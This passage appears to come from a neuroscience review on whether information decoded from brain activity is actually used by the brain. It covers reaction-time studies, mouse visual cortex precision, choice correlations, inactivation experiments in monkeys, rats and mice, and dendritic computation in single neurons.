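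Woolgar, who had defended the decoding of task rules in the dispute over reaction times, later led a study of what happens to decoded information when people make mistakes. According to MRC CBU's *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (2021), a summary by the Cambridge unit that took part, only activity in certain frontal and parietal regions predicted which kind of error a person would make.

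### Distance from the boundary

A decoder's output also has a size, which most studies discard when they count right and wrong answers. The distance of a response r from the decision boundary is

distance = |w·r + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the earlier example with two neurons, the weighted sums for the three cats were 2, 3 and 4 above the threshold. The third cat is the furthest from the dogs' side, so the evidence that it is a cat is clearest. If evidence builds up to a fixed level at a rate proportional to this distance, a response twice as far from the boundary leads to a decision in half the time. Reaction times should therefore be negatively correlated with distance. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, present the method as a way to link mental quantities to brain activity.

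Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues (2014) first tested the prediction with fMRI of human IT. People categorised images faster when the activity patterns for those images lay further from the boundary between animate and inanimate things, though this correlation came entirely from the animate images. The people in the scanner only looked at the images, and a separate group provided the reaction times, so extra activity during longer decisions can't explain the correlation.

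Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, repeated the test with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields outside the head with millisecond timing. People saw 24 images, each overlaid with a letter, and judged either whether the object was animate or whether the letter was a vowel. Animacy was decodable from 60 milliseconds after an image appeared, and decoding was best between 120 and 240 milliseconds. Distances correlated with reaction times at most time points from 60 milliseconds onwards. Distances measured during the letter task also predicted how quickly people categorised the objects in the animacy task, but not how quickly they judged the letters.

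The correlation disappeared between 160 and 180 milliseconds, although decoding was still good. The animate images were still on their own side of the boundary, but at nearly equal distances from it. The researchers suggest that the brain may not be using the decodable information during this period. That is possible, but distances that hardly differ are unlikely to predict differences in reaction time.

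Animate objects might also share shapes that inanimate ones lack. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time for categorizing the animacy, shape*, separated the two with four groups of images:

| | Blob-like | Bar-like |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | Pets (indoors) | Insects (outdoors) |
| Inanimate | Vegetables (outdoors) | Tools (indoors) |

In LOC, the average correlation between distance and reaction time (adjusted for accuracy) was −0.58 for animate images and −0.12 for inanimate ones. The inanimate data were reliable enough to allow a much stronger correlation, so noise doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that "inanimate" covers everything that isn't an animal, so an object can belong to it without being a typical example of anything.

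People also judged whether each object belonged indoors or outdoors. This is the exclusive-or problem again, since neither animacy nor shape alone determines the answer. The sum of each image's distances from the animacy and shape boundaries predicted reaction times only weakly for indoor objects in LOC (−0.12) and not at all for outdoor ones.

Distances in early visual cortex correlated weakly with reaction times for animate images (−0.13), although animacy could not be decoded there. Ritchie and Op de Beeck suggest that visual properties represented in this area affect how easily people categorise an object but are not enough to categorise it. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* describes the method's main inference as an assumption that information is relevant to behaviour if the expected correlation appears. This result weakens that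 inference, because the correlation appeared without any detectable information about the category.

The method is still useful for narrowing down candidate regions. In a thesis, Grootswagers (2022) describes a search of the brain for regions where activity carried decodable information. In only some of these regions did the activity also predict behaviour.

### Neurons that outperform the mouse

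Decoders can also distinguish stimuli far more finely than the animal does. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice viewing striped patterns. Linear decoders distinguished orientations 0.35 degrees apart using activity from V1 and 0.37 degrees apart using activity from higher visual areas. In another laboratory's behavioural experiments, mice needed a difference of about 29 degrees.

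Averaging can produce this precision from unreliable neurons. Suppose a single neuron could distinguish orientations 50 degrees apart (an invented figure) and every neuron's noise were independent. The threshold for N neurons would be

θ_N = 50 / √N

which is 0.35 degrees for 20,000 neurons. A reader that used only three of them would have a threshold of 29 degrees. Real downstream neurons have many more inputs than three, but poorly chosen weights could waste most of them. Evidence on how well the brain chooses is mixed. According to *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses*, some studies suggest that the visual system gives more weight to the neurons that are most reliable and relevant, and others that it pools sensitive and insensitive neurons fairly crudely.

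Precision may also be lost later, when the mouse remembers the rule, makes a decision or chooses an action. Stringer and colleagues found that variability in V1 did not explain variability in the mice's choices during a discrimination task, and that activity related to behaviour arose across a network of non-sensory areas. They concluded that downstream decoders, rather than noise in the visual cortex, limit perception in mice. However, *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), a news release from the team's institute, Janelia, notes that several other studies found neural precision much closer to behavioural precision. Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the project, suspects that those studies recorded too few neurons.

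Some of the gap probably comes from the behavioural task. In *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination*, three mice retrained on orientations 15 degrees apart chose correctly about 90% of the time, so 29 degrees is not a fixed limit of mouse vision. But 15 degrees is more than 40 times the neural threshold. The stimuli matter too. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (Sriram, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that stimuli at the threshold of perception, unlike longer, high-contrast ones, evoke sparse, unreliable responses in V1. Stringer and colleagues report, however, that neither stimulus properties nor the animals' arousal could account for the discrepancy in their data.

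Stringer and colleagues suggest that a mouse might also use fine orientation information as a first step in another computation, rather than to report orientation. A poor match between decoded information and one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the brain ignores that information altogether.

### Choice correlations

In another test, the experimenter repeats the same stimulus and checks whether random trial-to-trial fluctuations in a single neuron's firing correlate with the animal's choices. For example, when a neuron that responds most strongly to vertical stripes fires a little more than usual, the animal may be a little more likely to answer "vertical". The strength of this relation is the neuron's choice correlation.

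A neuron can have a strong choice correlation without affecting the choice, so the correlation alone is not proof of use. Suppose an animal's decision depends on neuron 1 and not on neuron 2. Neuron 1's choice correlation is 0.4, and the noise in the two neurons has a correlation of 0.5. In a simple linear model, neuron 2 then has a choice correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, although cutting its output would not change the decision. The choice can also cause the activity. After the animal decides that a stimulus is vertical, feedback from other areas may raise the activity of neurons in the visual cortex that respond most to vertical stripes. Timing helps to distinguish whether the activity causes the choice or the choice causes the activity, but an early correlation could still come from an expectation that the animal had before the stimulus appeared.

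Weak choice correlations are just as hard to interpret. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* gives the value expected if the brain reads a population in the best possible way:

choice correlation of a neuron = threshold of the population / threshold of the neuron

With the hypothetical single-neuron threshold of 50 degrees and a population threshold of 0.35 degrees, the predicted choice correlation is 0.007, far too small to detect in an ordinary experiment. An ideal decoder uses so many neurons that each contributes little. This fits recordings from monkey V1, where fewer than 7% of neurons had significant choice correlations.

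The same reasoning applies to the decoded output of a whole population. Suppose a mouse relied entirely on V1 and decoded its activity perfectly, but added errors at a later stage. If V1's errors were about 0.35 degrees and the mouse's total errors about 29 degrees, V1 would account for (0.35/29)², or about 0.015%, of the variance in the mouse's responses. The mice that Stringer and colleagues studied could therefore have depended entirely on V1, even though V1 variability did not explain their choices. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* reports that silencing V1 early in its response impairs orientation discrimination.

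### Two areas with the same signal

Behavioural comparisons are most useful for ruling out candidate decoders. Ordinary decoding would find information about objects in V4, but Majaj and colleagues' tests show that a linear decoder of V4 would make a pattern of errors that does not match behaviour. Behaviour can also help to choose between decoders of the same area. *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex* compares four linear decoders of IT by how well each predicts monkeys' judgements of whether they have seen an image before. The decoders differ only in how they set their weights and threshold.

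A match is less conclusive, because activity can predict behaviour without contributing to it. If a second area received an exact copy of IT's activity but had no influence on the animal's answer, a decoder fitted to that area would reproduce the same errors across the 64 tests, the same distances from the boundary and the same difference between correct and incorrect trials. No comparison of recordings with behaviour could distinguish the two areas. To find out which one the animal relies on, an experimenter would have to disturb one and leave the other intact.

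## Inactivation experiments on decodable signals

Researchers inactivate a brain area by temporarily silencing its neurons, to see whether behaviour changes. Two methods are common. In the first, they inject muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, through a thin tube. It stops nearby cells from firing but spares nerve fibres that only pass through the area. The second method, optogenetics, is faster. Researchers make certain neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then use a laser to silence the area for as little as a fraction of a second.

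Decodable signals are so widespread that recordings alone give little idea of which areas to test. In the brain-wide map by Meshulam and colleagues, which covers more than 600,000 neurons, information about the visual stimulus first appeared briefly in visual areas, while signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. All of these regions might help the mouse turn the wheel, or a few might produce the movement while the others only receive signals about it.

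### Two areas in a motion task

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared the motion area MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of parietal cortex whose neurons fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. Two monkeys kept their eyes on a central point while 19 striped patches appeared for about a second, divided into seven short pulses. In each pulse, some patches drifted in the same direction and the others flickered. The monkeys had to judge the net direction over all seven pulses and then report it by looking at one of two targets.

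MT neurons responded to the strength and direction of the motion. LIP neurons gradually fired more when the motion favoured the target in their part of space, and their firing rose faster when the motion was stronger, as one would expect if they add up evidence over time. LIP firing was also more closely related to the monkey's choices than MT firing was. Katz and colleagues measured this with choice probability, which is the chance of correctly telling, from a neuron's firing on two trials with identical motion but different choices, which trial led to which choice. A choice probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

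The researchers then injected muscimol at the places where they had found the most typical neurons. Electrodes at least a millimetre away confirmed that the surrounding cells had fallen silent, and the team estimated that each inactivation covered a sphere at least 2.5 millimetres in radius. They described the monkeys' choices before and after with the curve

P(contralateral choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

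where a contralateral choice is one towards the side opposite the LIP under study. The variable x is the strength of the motion, positive towards that side and negative away from it. The number α measures the monkey's bias and β its sensitivity to motion.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity (β) | −68.5% | −3.7%, not significant |

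At a motion strength where an unbiased monkey is normally right 90% of the time, the loss of sensitivity would, according to the curve, lower accuracy to 67% after MT inactivation and to 89% after LIP inactivation. LIP inactivation didn't measurably change the monkeys' bias either.

After MT inactivation, the monkeys still performed normally when the motion appeared in a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not serve, so the inactivation had not simply made them drowsy. To check that the drug had an effect in LIP, Katz and colleagues also gave the monkeys a free choice between two remembered targets. After LIP inactivation, the monkeys chose the contralateral target about 9% less often, and their eye movements towards that side were slightly less accurate.

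The LIP result is also fairly precise. The reported test statistic implies that the data are compatible with effects ranging from roughly a 9% loss of sensitivity to a 2% gain. LIP could therefore make a small contribution, but not one as large as MT's under these conditions. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear critical for the decision and might result from feedback or long training.

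### The dispute over LIP

In the main LIP experiments, one of the choice targets was in the part of the visual field that inactivation affected, and the motion was outside it. Katz and colleagues had copied this arrangement from earlier recording studies, and they noted that nobody had tried the reverse. *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions* (Zhou and Freedman, 2019) tested both arrangements. LIP inactivation impaired decisions in both, but more when the visual stimulus was in the affected part of the field than when a response target was. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes this result as a causal role for LIP in evaluating relevant stimuli.

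If so, LIP contributes to such decisions, but perhaps less through its best-known signal, the gradual rise in firing. The rise that Katz and colleagues recorded was related to where the monkey would look, whereas Zhou and Freedman's larger effect was related to the stimulus it was viewing.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that unaffected parts of the brain had made up for the loss of LIP in earlier experiments. They first mapped the LIP neurons that keep firing while a monkey waits to make an eye movement, and found that these extended over 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back. In three monkeys, they spread several muscimol injections across this region. In a fourth, they used a virus to give LIP neurons an artificial receptor that silenced them when the monkey received the drug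 clozapine. They estimate that they inactivated about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had.

Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two flashes had come first. During the first 100 trials of the first inactivation session, all four chose the contralateral target less often than before. In most sessions, this bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by the 500th, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

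The recovery was specific to the decision task. At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side at the same time, and both monkeys still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side.

The evidence for recovery within sessions has a weakness. The combined curves that show the bias fading include only sessions that began with a significant bias. Some of those sessions will have started with an unusually large bias by chance, so part of the decline would have happened even without recovery. This selection doesn't affect the bias in each monkey's first session or the weakening of the bias across sessions.

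Compensation at most partly explains why Katz and colleagues found no clear effect of inactivating LIP. Their sessions had a median of 409 trials, and each monkey had 9 or 12 sessions with LIP inactivation, so averaging could have hidden a brief effect. But a running average over 40 trials showed no early drop in accuracy, and they also found no change in 13 sessions in which they tested the monkeys while the drug was still being infused. In six further sessions, they put both targets in the affected part of the visual field so that the other hemisphere could help less, and performance still didn't clearly change.

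Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections left many relevant LIP neurons active, which would make the initial effect weaker and the recovery faster. They also suspect that the striped patches were so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time. Katz and colleagues had also tried ordinary moving dots and found no sign of an impairment, but they did so in only two experiments. Jeurissen and colleagues did not run the obvious test, which is to repeat Katz and colleagues' task with larger injections.

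If LIP held the monkey's only running total of the evidence, silencing it should have made the monkey less sensitive to the motion. Jeurissen and colleagues found a consistent bias in its choices, but only inconsistent effects on sensitivity. They point out that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both alternatives, so one would expect silencing one side to cause a bias. But neglect of one side of space would also cause a bias. The experiment is good evidence that LIP affects choices, and weaker evidence that the brain reads accumulated evidence from it.

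### Rats that compare clicks

Experiments on rats found a similar mismatch between the results of recording and inactivation. *Distinct relationships of parietal and prefrontal cortices to evidence accumulation* (Hanks, Kopec and colleagues, 2015) describes a task in which rats heard two streams of clicks, one from the left and one from the right. The rat kept its nose in a central port until the clicks ended, then had to go to the side that had played more clicks. The researchers recorded from posterior parietal cortex (PPC) and the frontal orienting fields (FOF), an area near the front of the brain that helps control turning movements.

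Average firing was similar in the two areas, ramping up or down with the evidence. To distinguish them, Hanks and colleagues fitted a model to each rat's choices and estimated how much evidence the rat had accumulated at each moment. Firing in PPC changed smoothly with this running total. Firing in FOF changed more sharply around zero, so it mainly indicated which side had more evidence. From these recordings alone, an experimenter might reasonably conclude that PPC stores the running total.

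In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) silenced both areas with muscimol in 14 rats performing the same task. They also included trials with no clicks, on which choosing either side earned a reward.

| Area silenced | Decisions about clicks | Free choices |
|---|---|---|
| FOF on one side | 52% bias | Significant bias |
| PPC on one side | 4% bias, not significant | 26% bias |
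| FOF on both sides | Accuracy down 10.3% | Not tested |
| PPC on both sides | Accuracy down 3.6% | Not tested |
| FOF on both sides, PPC on one | 15% bias | Not tested |

All the biases are towards the silenced side. For clicks, the bias is accuracy on trials where the silenced side was correct minus accuracy on trials where the other side was correct.

PPC inactivation had little effect on decisions about clicks even at very high doses, although it changed the rats' free choices. Its effect on click decisions became clear only when FOF was also silenced. Erlich and colleagues infer that PPC may have a weak influence that a stronger signal from FOF normally overrides. They limit their conclusion to decisions based on sounds.

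FOF inactivation clearly impaired the rats. With FOF silenced on both sides, they behaved as if their memory for clicks leaked away in about a quarter of a second. This impairment did not establish whether FOF accumulates the evidence itself or passes on the result from an accumulator elsewhere. The data from one-sided inactivation fitted the second account better. In the best simple model, the rat reached its decision normally, and then about half of its decisions for the side opposite the silenced FOF turned into decisions for the silenced side.

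Hanks and colleagues tested the two accounts by silencing FOF on one side with light at different times. If FOF accumulated the evidence, silencing it should affect the rat's choice at any point during the clicks. Silencing it for the second half of a one-second stimulus produced a bias of 10.6%, about as much as silencing it for the whole trial. Silencing it for the first half had a significantly smaller effect, indistinguishable from zero. FOF carried a readable provisional choice throughout the stimulus, but the rat's answer depended on FOF mainly at the end.

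The brain may still have used the early signal, and other areas may have restored it once the light went off. But early silencing can affect performance on this task if it's done in the right area. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that silencing the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, early in the clicks had a larger effect than silencing FOF.

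### Why a null result is weaker evidence

The combined inactivation of PPC and FOF illustrates how redundancy can hide an area's contribution. In an extreme case, a downstream neuron might fire whenever either of two areas signals "left". Silencing either area alone would not change the neuron's firing, so experiments that silenced one area at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though the neuron depends entirely on the pair.

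An inactivation experiment can miss a contribution for reasons other than redundancy. The drug may leave many of the relevant neurons active, or another area may take over. According to Jeurissen and colleagues, an earlier experiment that suppressed MT neurons with light found compensation within a single trial, even though muscimol has a large effect in MT. Baker and colleagues note that a representation can also affect behaviour after a delay, through memory, which a test of the current trial would miss.

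Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an experiment finds an impairment in 60% of cases in which the area contributes to the task, and in 5% of cases in which it doesn't. Then

evidence from an impairment = 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 to 1 that the area contributes

evidence from a null result = 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4 to 1 that it does not

If the experiment could detect 90% of real contributions, a null result would be 9.5 times as likely when there was no contribution as when there was one. Null results are therefore most informative when researchers silence a large volume, collect many sessions and show that the same inactivation changes some other behaviour. By that standard, the LIP result of Katz and colleagues is better than most, though it's hard to estimate the chance that the brain compensated.

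Impairments can also mislead, because suddenly silencing one area changes the input to others, and the deficit may arise because those areas no longer work properly. Jeurissen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a successful inactivation doesn't necessarily implicate the targeted tissue. In the rat experiments, the rats could still go to whichever port lit up during FOF inactivation, which rules out a general problem with movement but not every indirect effect on other areas.

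### Which of the signals mattered?

Inactivation removes every signal in an area at once, so even a well-controlled impairment doesn't show which signal was responsible. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, tried to identify it by comparing maps of decodable information with a map of the effects of inactivation.

The mice saw striped patches on two screens and turned a wheel to bring the one with higher contrast to the centre. If neither screen showed a patch, the mouse had to hold the wheel still. This third option let the experimenters separate two easily confused signals, one for whether the mouse would move and one for which way it would turn the wheel.

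Images of activity across the upper surface of the cortex showed that the widespread signal was about moving at all. Shortly before a movement, decoders could tell from most of the imaged regions whether the mouse was about to move. They could not tell from any region whether it would choose left or right. Electrodes did find some neurons that predicted the direction, but these were rare:

| Area | Neurons encoding the opposite-side stimulus | Neurons predicting any movement | Neurons predicting left or right | Shift in choices after inactivation |
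|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | None above chance | 35% |
| Secondary motor cortex | 5.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% | 22% |
| Primary motor cortex | None above chance | 15.3% | 1.8% | None detected |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | None above chance | 20.1% | 3.0% | None detected |

The percentages of neurons for visual cortex were measured in its primary area, but the effect of inactivation is for visual cortex as a whole. Light spreads too far in the tissue to silence the primary area alone.

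To obtain the last column, the researchers aimed a laser at one of 52 sites while the mouse performed the task. The light activated inhibitory neurons, which silenced their neighbours. Silencing biased the mouse's choices only in visual cortex and secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. The mouse then behaved as if the stimulus on the side opposite the silenced site were not there. Across sites, the size of this bias correlated closely with how well activity at the site distinguished whether that stimulus was present, but not with how well it predicted movement. Silencing primary motor and somatosensory cortex, where the movement signal was strongest, had only minor effects on whether the mouse moved.

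The timing of the effects supported the same conclusion, since silencing visual and frontal cortex with 25-millisecond laser pulses reduced accuracy most at about the times when the stimulus was easiest to decode from them. The team also built a model that turned activity in the two areas into a choice, and it predicted the effects of inactivation without further fitting. Together, these results are good evidence that the mice relied on the sensory signals in these areas. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiments never removed the sensory signal from frontal cortex while leaving the movement signal in place.

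Inactivating other areas may have had weak effects partly because the task was easy, since a mouse can solve it by comparing two patches that stay on the screen. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* used a task where mice must add up evidence from towers on either side. It reports that inactivating any of several areas caused deficits, and that the affected timescale depended on the area. Whether an area's signal is needed can therefore depend on the task.

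Another way to identify the relevant signal is to predict the exact form of the impairment. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* tested the hypothesis that the superior colliculus detects when enough evidence has accumulated for a monkey to commit to a choice. Damage to such a detector should act like a higher decision threshold for one of the two choices, making that choice slower and less frequent. After muscimol injections on one side of the superior colliculus, the monkeys' choices and reaction times were consistent with a threshold 31.9% higher for the contralateral choice. This pattern is more informative than a drop in accuracy, which many faults could cause.

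### Silencing parts of IT

Comparisons with behaviour can't distinguish IT from a second area that has a copy of its activity. Inactivation provides some evidence that monkeys use IT itself. In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) trained monkeys to judge whether a face was male or female. They suppressed small parts of IT with light in some experiments and muscimol in others. With either method, suppressing parts rich in neurons that prefer faces made the monkeys worse at judging faces on the opposite side of the visual field. Suppressing other parts of IT produced no detectable change.

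Comparing the two parts of IT is useful because both received the same light or drug, so a general disturbance of the brain or a reaction to the procedure should have impaired the monkeys in either case. But the experiment involved only faces, which are unusual in having such large clusters of neurons devoted to them.

Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible inactivation of different millimeter-scale regions of primate IT*, extended the approach to other objects. Monkeys performed several object-discrimination tests, mixed from trial to trial, while muscimol silenced a few millimetres of IT. Each inactivation impaired some tests more than others, again mainly for objects on the side opposite the inactivated site. The pattern of impairment tended to be more similar between neighbouring sites than between distant ones.

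The researchers could also use how well the neurons at a site had distinguished the objects in a test to predict whether inactivating the site would impair performance on that test. This links decodability to use much more closely than a general loss of recognition would, because it connects a particular decodable distinction to a particular deficit. It does not show that later areas read IT by taking a weighted sum, since a nonlinear readout could also get worse at distinguishing two objects after losing the neurons that responded most differently to them.

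The prediction could have failed. In LIP, Katz and colleagues inactivated the neurons most closely related to the monkeys' choices and could not detect an effect on the motion task. In the mice, neurons that predicted movement were most common in areas that the animals could largely do without. Decodability seems to be a better guide to whether the brain uses a signal when the decoded variable is an input the animal needs, such as an object's identity, than when it is the animal's own decision or movement. Signals about a decision can spread to areas that had no part in making it.

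Silencing an area's neurons can sometimes reveal that a signal recorded there has spread from elsewhere. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* measured choice-related signals in the local field potentials of MT and V4 before and after silencing spiking there. Local field potentials are slow voltage changes that partly reflect the input to an area. A signal that survives when local neurons stop firing must have come from elsewhere. The experiment attributes choice signals in different frequency bands to different sources, so one recording site can carry both local signals and signals from elsewhere at once.

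### Neurons that only carry a copy

A model by Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, shows how a neuron can carry a perfectly readable signal without contributing to the computation behind it. In the model, a large network computes with a few hidden variables. In the simplest case there is one, κ, which might store whether an animal has chosen left or right. Leaving out external input and letting the network settle,

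κ = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_N r_N) / N

r_i = tanh(m_i κ)

where r_i is the activity of neuron i and tanh is a curve that keeps activity between −1 and 1. The first equation describes how the neurons jointly determine κ, and the second how κ determines the activity of each neuron.

How well an experimenter can decode κ from a neuron depends on the neuron's weight m_i. If m_i is zero, the neuron's activity doesn't vary with κ. The neuron's contribution to κ depends on a second weight, n_i. A neuron with a large m_i can have an n_i of zero, in which case Dinc and colleagues call it redundant.

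Suppose a network has three neurons with the same m_i, so κ can be decoded equally well from each. Neurons 1 and 2 have equal, positive values of n_i, and neuron 3 has n_i = 0. Silencing neuron 1 immediately halves κ. Silencing neuron 3, or forcing it to signal the opposite choice, does not change κ. Fitting a linear decoder to recordings from the three neurons could not reveal this difference, and the decoder might give neuron 3 the largest weight if that neuron's recording had the least noise.

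Dinc and colleagues tested a larger version of this idea in a simulated network that had learned to remember two binary digits. They added 100 redundant neurons, then randomly connected all the neurons, making the new connections about twice as variable in strength as the ones that performed the task. The redundant neurons then affected the activity of the others, but disturbing them did not change the network's memory, whereas disturbing the original neurons did. So a complete map of the connections would not have made it obvious which neurons the memory depended on.

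The researchers built the redundancy into this network by hand, so the simulation shows only that redundant neurons are possible. In networks they trained on a similar task with three digits, the two kinds of weight were strongly correlated, and few neurons, if any, were redundant. Idle copies would not help a network that performs only one task. But brain areas also communicate with each other, and Dinc and colleagues suggest that an area might use redundant neurons to send its results elsewhere.

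Such a neuron would be redundant only for the computation in its own area. If the receiving area used the copy to plan the animal's next move, silencing the neuron could disrupt that move without changing the current decision.

A signal found in many brain regions can easily be mistaken for one that the regions communicate to each other. In the same paper, for example, Dinc and colleagues reanalysed recordings from up to eight regions of mouse cortex during a task in which mice had to lick after one picture and refrain after another. Linear decoders identified the type of trial about as well as nonlinear ones did. The team chose this variable because they thought it was general enough for the regions to be communicating it to each other. But on correct trials, the type of trial also determined whether the mouse would lick, and Zatka-Haas and colleagues found that information about whether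 a mouse will move is widespread even in areas whose inactivation has little effect.

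## Whether a neuron is a linear reader

Silencing an area can show that the brain needs its activity, but not how the receiving neurons combine that activity. A neuron that worked exactly like a linear decoder would be a point neuron, one that treats all its inputs as if they arrived in one place. A real cortical neuron receives its inputs at thousands of synapses spread over branches called dendrites, and the effect of one input can depend on which others are active nearby.

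### Why location matters

Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have two kinds of receptor at their excitatory synapses. AMPA receptors let current in whenever a spike arrives, but NMDA receptors let in much current only if the local voltage has already risen. Active synapses therefore make their neighbours more effective. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, the dendrite produces its own spike, which may not spread beyond the branch where it started.

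In 2004, researchers recorded the voltage at the cell body of pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex while stimulating two spots on the thin dendrites, first separately and then together. When the spots were on different branches, the joint response was close to the sum of the separate responses. When they were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on one branch, weak inputs also added up normally. But once the response at the cell body reached about 3.3 millivolts, it jumped to roughly 2.6 times the sum. Very strong inputs produced slightly less than the sum. The jump occurred even when the two inputs arrived up to 40 milliseconds apart. Drugs that block NMDA receptors abolished the jump in seven of ten neurons and greatly reduced it in the other three.

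### A neuron with two layers

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, had already proposed a formula with this property:

output = g(Σ_j a_j s(Σ_i w_ij x_i))

Here x_i is the activity of input i, and w_ij is the strength of its synapse on branch j. Each branch adds up its inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve s. The cell body then adds up the branches with weights a_j and applies a threshold function g. If s were a straight line, the model would reduce to a point neuron.

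In an invented example, inputs A and B share one branch, and C and D share another. An input that is active alone on its branch contributes 1, but two active on the same branch together contribute 4. The neuron fires if the total exceeds 3.

| Active inputs | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Total | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| C and D | 0 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
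| B and D | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |

A point neuron cannot fire when inputs A and B are active together, and when C and D are, yet stay silent for A with C and for B with D. If w is the weight of each input and θ is the firing threshold, firing for the first two pairs requires w_A + w_B > θ and w_C + w_D > θ, so the four weights must add up to more than 2θ. Staying silent for the last two pairs requires w_A + w_C < θ and w_B + w_D < θ, so the same weights must add up to less than 2θ. A single neuron with suitably grouped synapses can read some distinctions that a linear decoder misses.

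Poirazi and colleagues' evidence came from a detailed simulation of a hippocampal cell. The formula predicted the simulated cell's firing rate from the activity of dozens of synapses, with each of several dozen thin dendrites acting as a separate branch. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*, another simulation study, also reports that a two-layer model was sufficient to predict firing rates and a point-neuron model was not. In *Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis*, Oviedo and Reyes (2012) recorded from rat slices while injecting currents that mimicked barrages of synaptic input. The resulting voltages added linearly for small barrages and more than linearly for larger ones.

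In the two-layer model, s and g both increase with their input, so extra excitation can never reduce the output. Without inhibition, such a neuron can't compute exclusive-or, which requires two inputs together to have less effect than either one alone.

### Dendritic spikes that shrink

Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a kind of dendritic spike that could in principle remove this limit. They used brain tissue that surgeons had taken from patients with epilepsy or tumours, and placed one electrode in a neuron's dendrite and another at its cell body. Current injected into the dendrite set off spikes carried by calcium. A spike at the cell body has nearly the same height however strong the current is. These dendritic spikes were tallest when the current just reached the threshold, and they shrank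 as it increased. By the average of the curves fitted to 12 dendrites, a current of twice the threshold would leave a fraction

e^(−(2 − 1)/0.39) ≈ 0.08

of the full height.

Gidon and colleagues measured the shrinking spikes but demonstrated exclusive-or only in a simulation. They gave a model neuron two groups of 25 excitatory synapses on the same part of a dendrite. Either group alone set off a large dendritic spike, and both together produced a much smaller one. Adding inhibition to the same region brought the large spike back, so the result depends on the balance of excitation and inhibition.

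It is also uncertain how often this would change the neuron's output. In the recordings, the dendritic spikes triggered spikes at the cell body in only 17 of 37 cells. Of 12 cells in which they did so repeatedly, four fired less when the dendritic current increased. Gidon and colleagues propose that the dendrite computes exclusive-or but the cell body computes an ordinary "or", which a point neuron can compute. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the study, said in a news item from ECN, a neuroscience centre in Berlin, that researchers still lack information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

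Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested the idea with more realistic input, again in simulation. Each synapse received its own random train of spikes. Either pathway alone made the cell body fire, but both together silenced it, because sustained excitation held the dendrite at a voltage where its spikes were small. This worked in neurons of three shapes, with either clustered or dispersed synapses, but failed when all the synapses in a pathway were active at the same instant. The simulations show that the mechanism tolerates irregular input, but because they use Gidon and colleagues' equations for the dendritic spike, they aren't independent evidence that living neurons use it.

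### Seven layers to imitate one cell

Another way to measure how far a neuron departs from a weighted sum is to find the smallest artificial network that can imitate it. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from rat cortex. They gave the simulated cell random input and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond.

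A network with a single hidden unit could imitate a simple point neuron. For the pyramidal cell, the researchers got a good fit only with seven layers of 128 units each, which explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. After they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer fitted about as well. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers.

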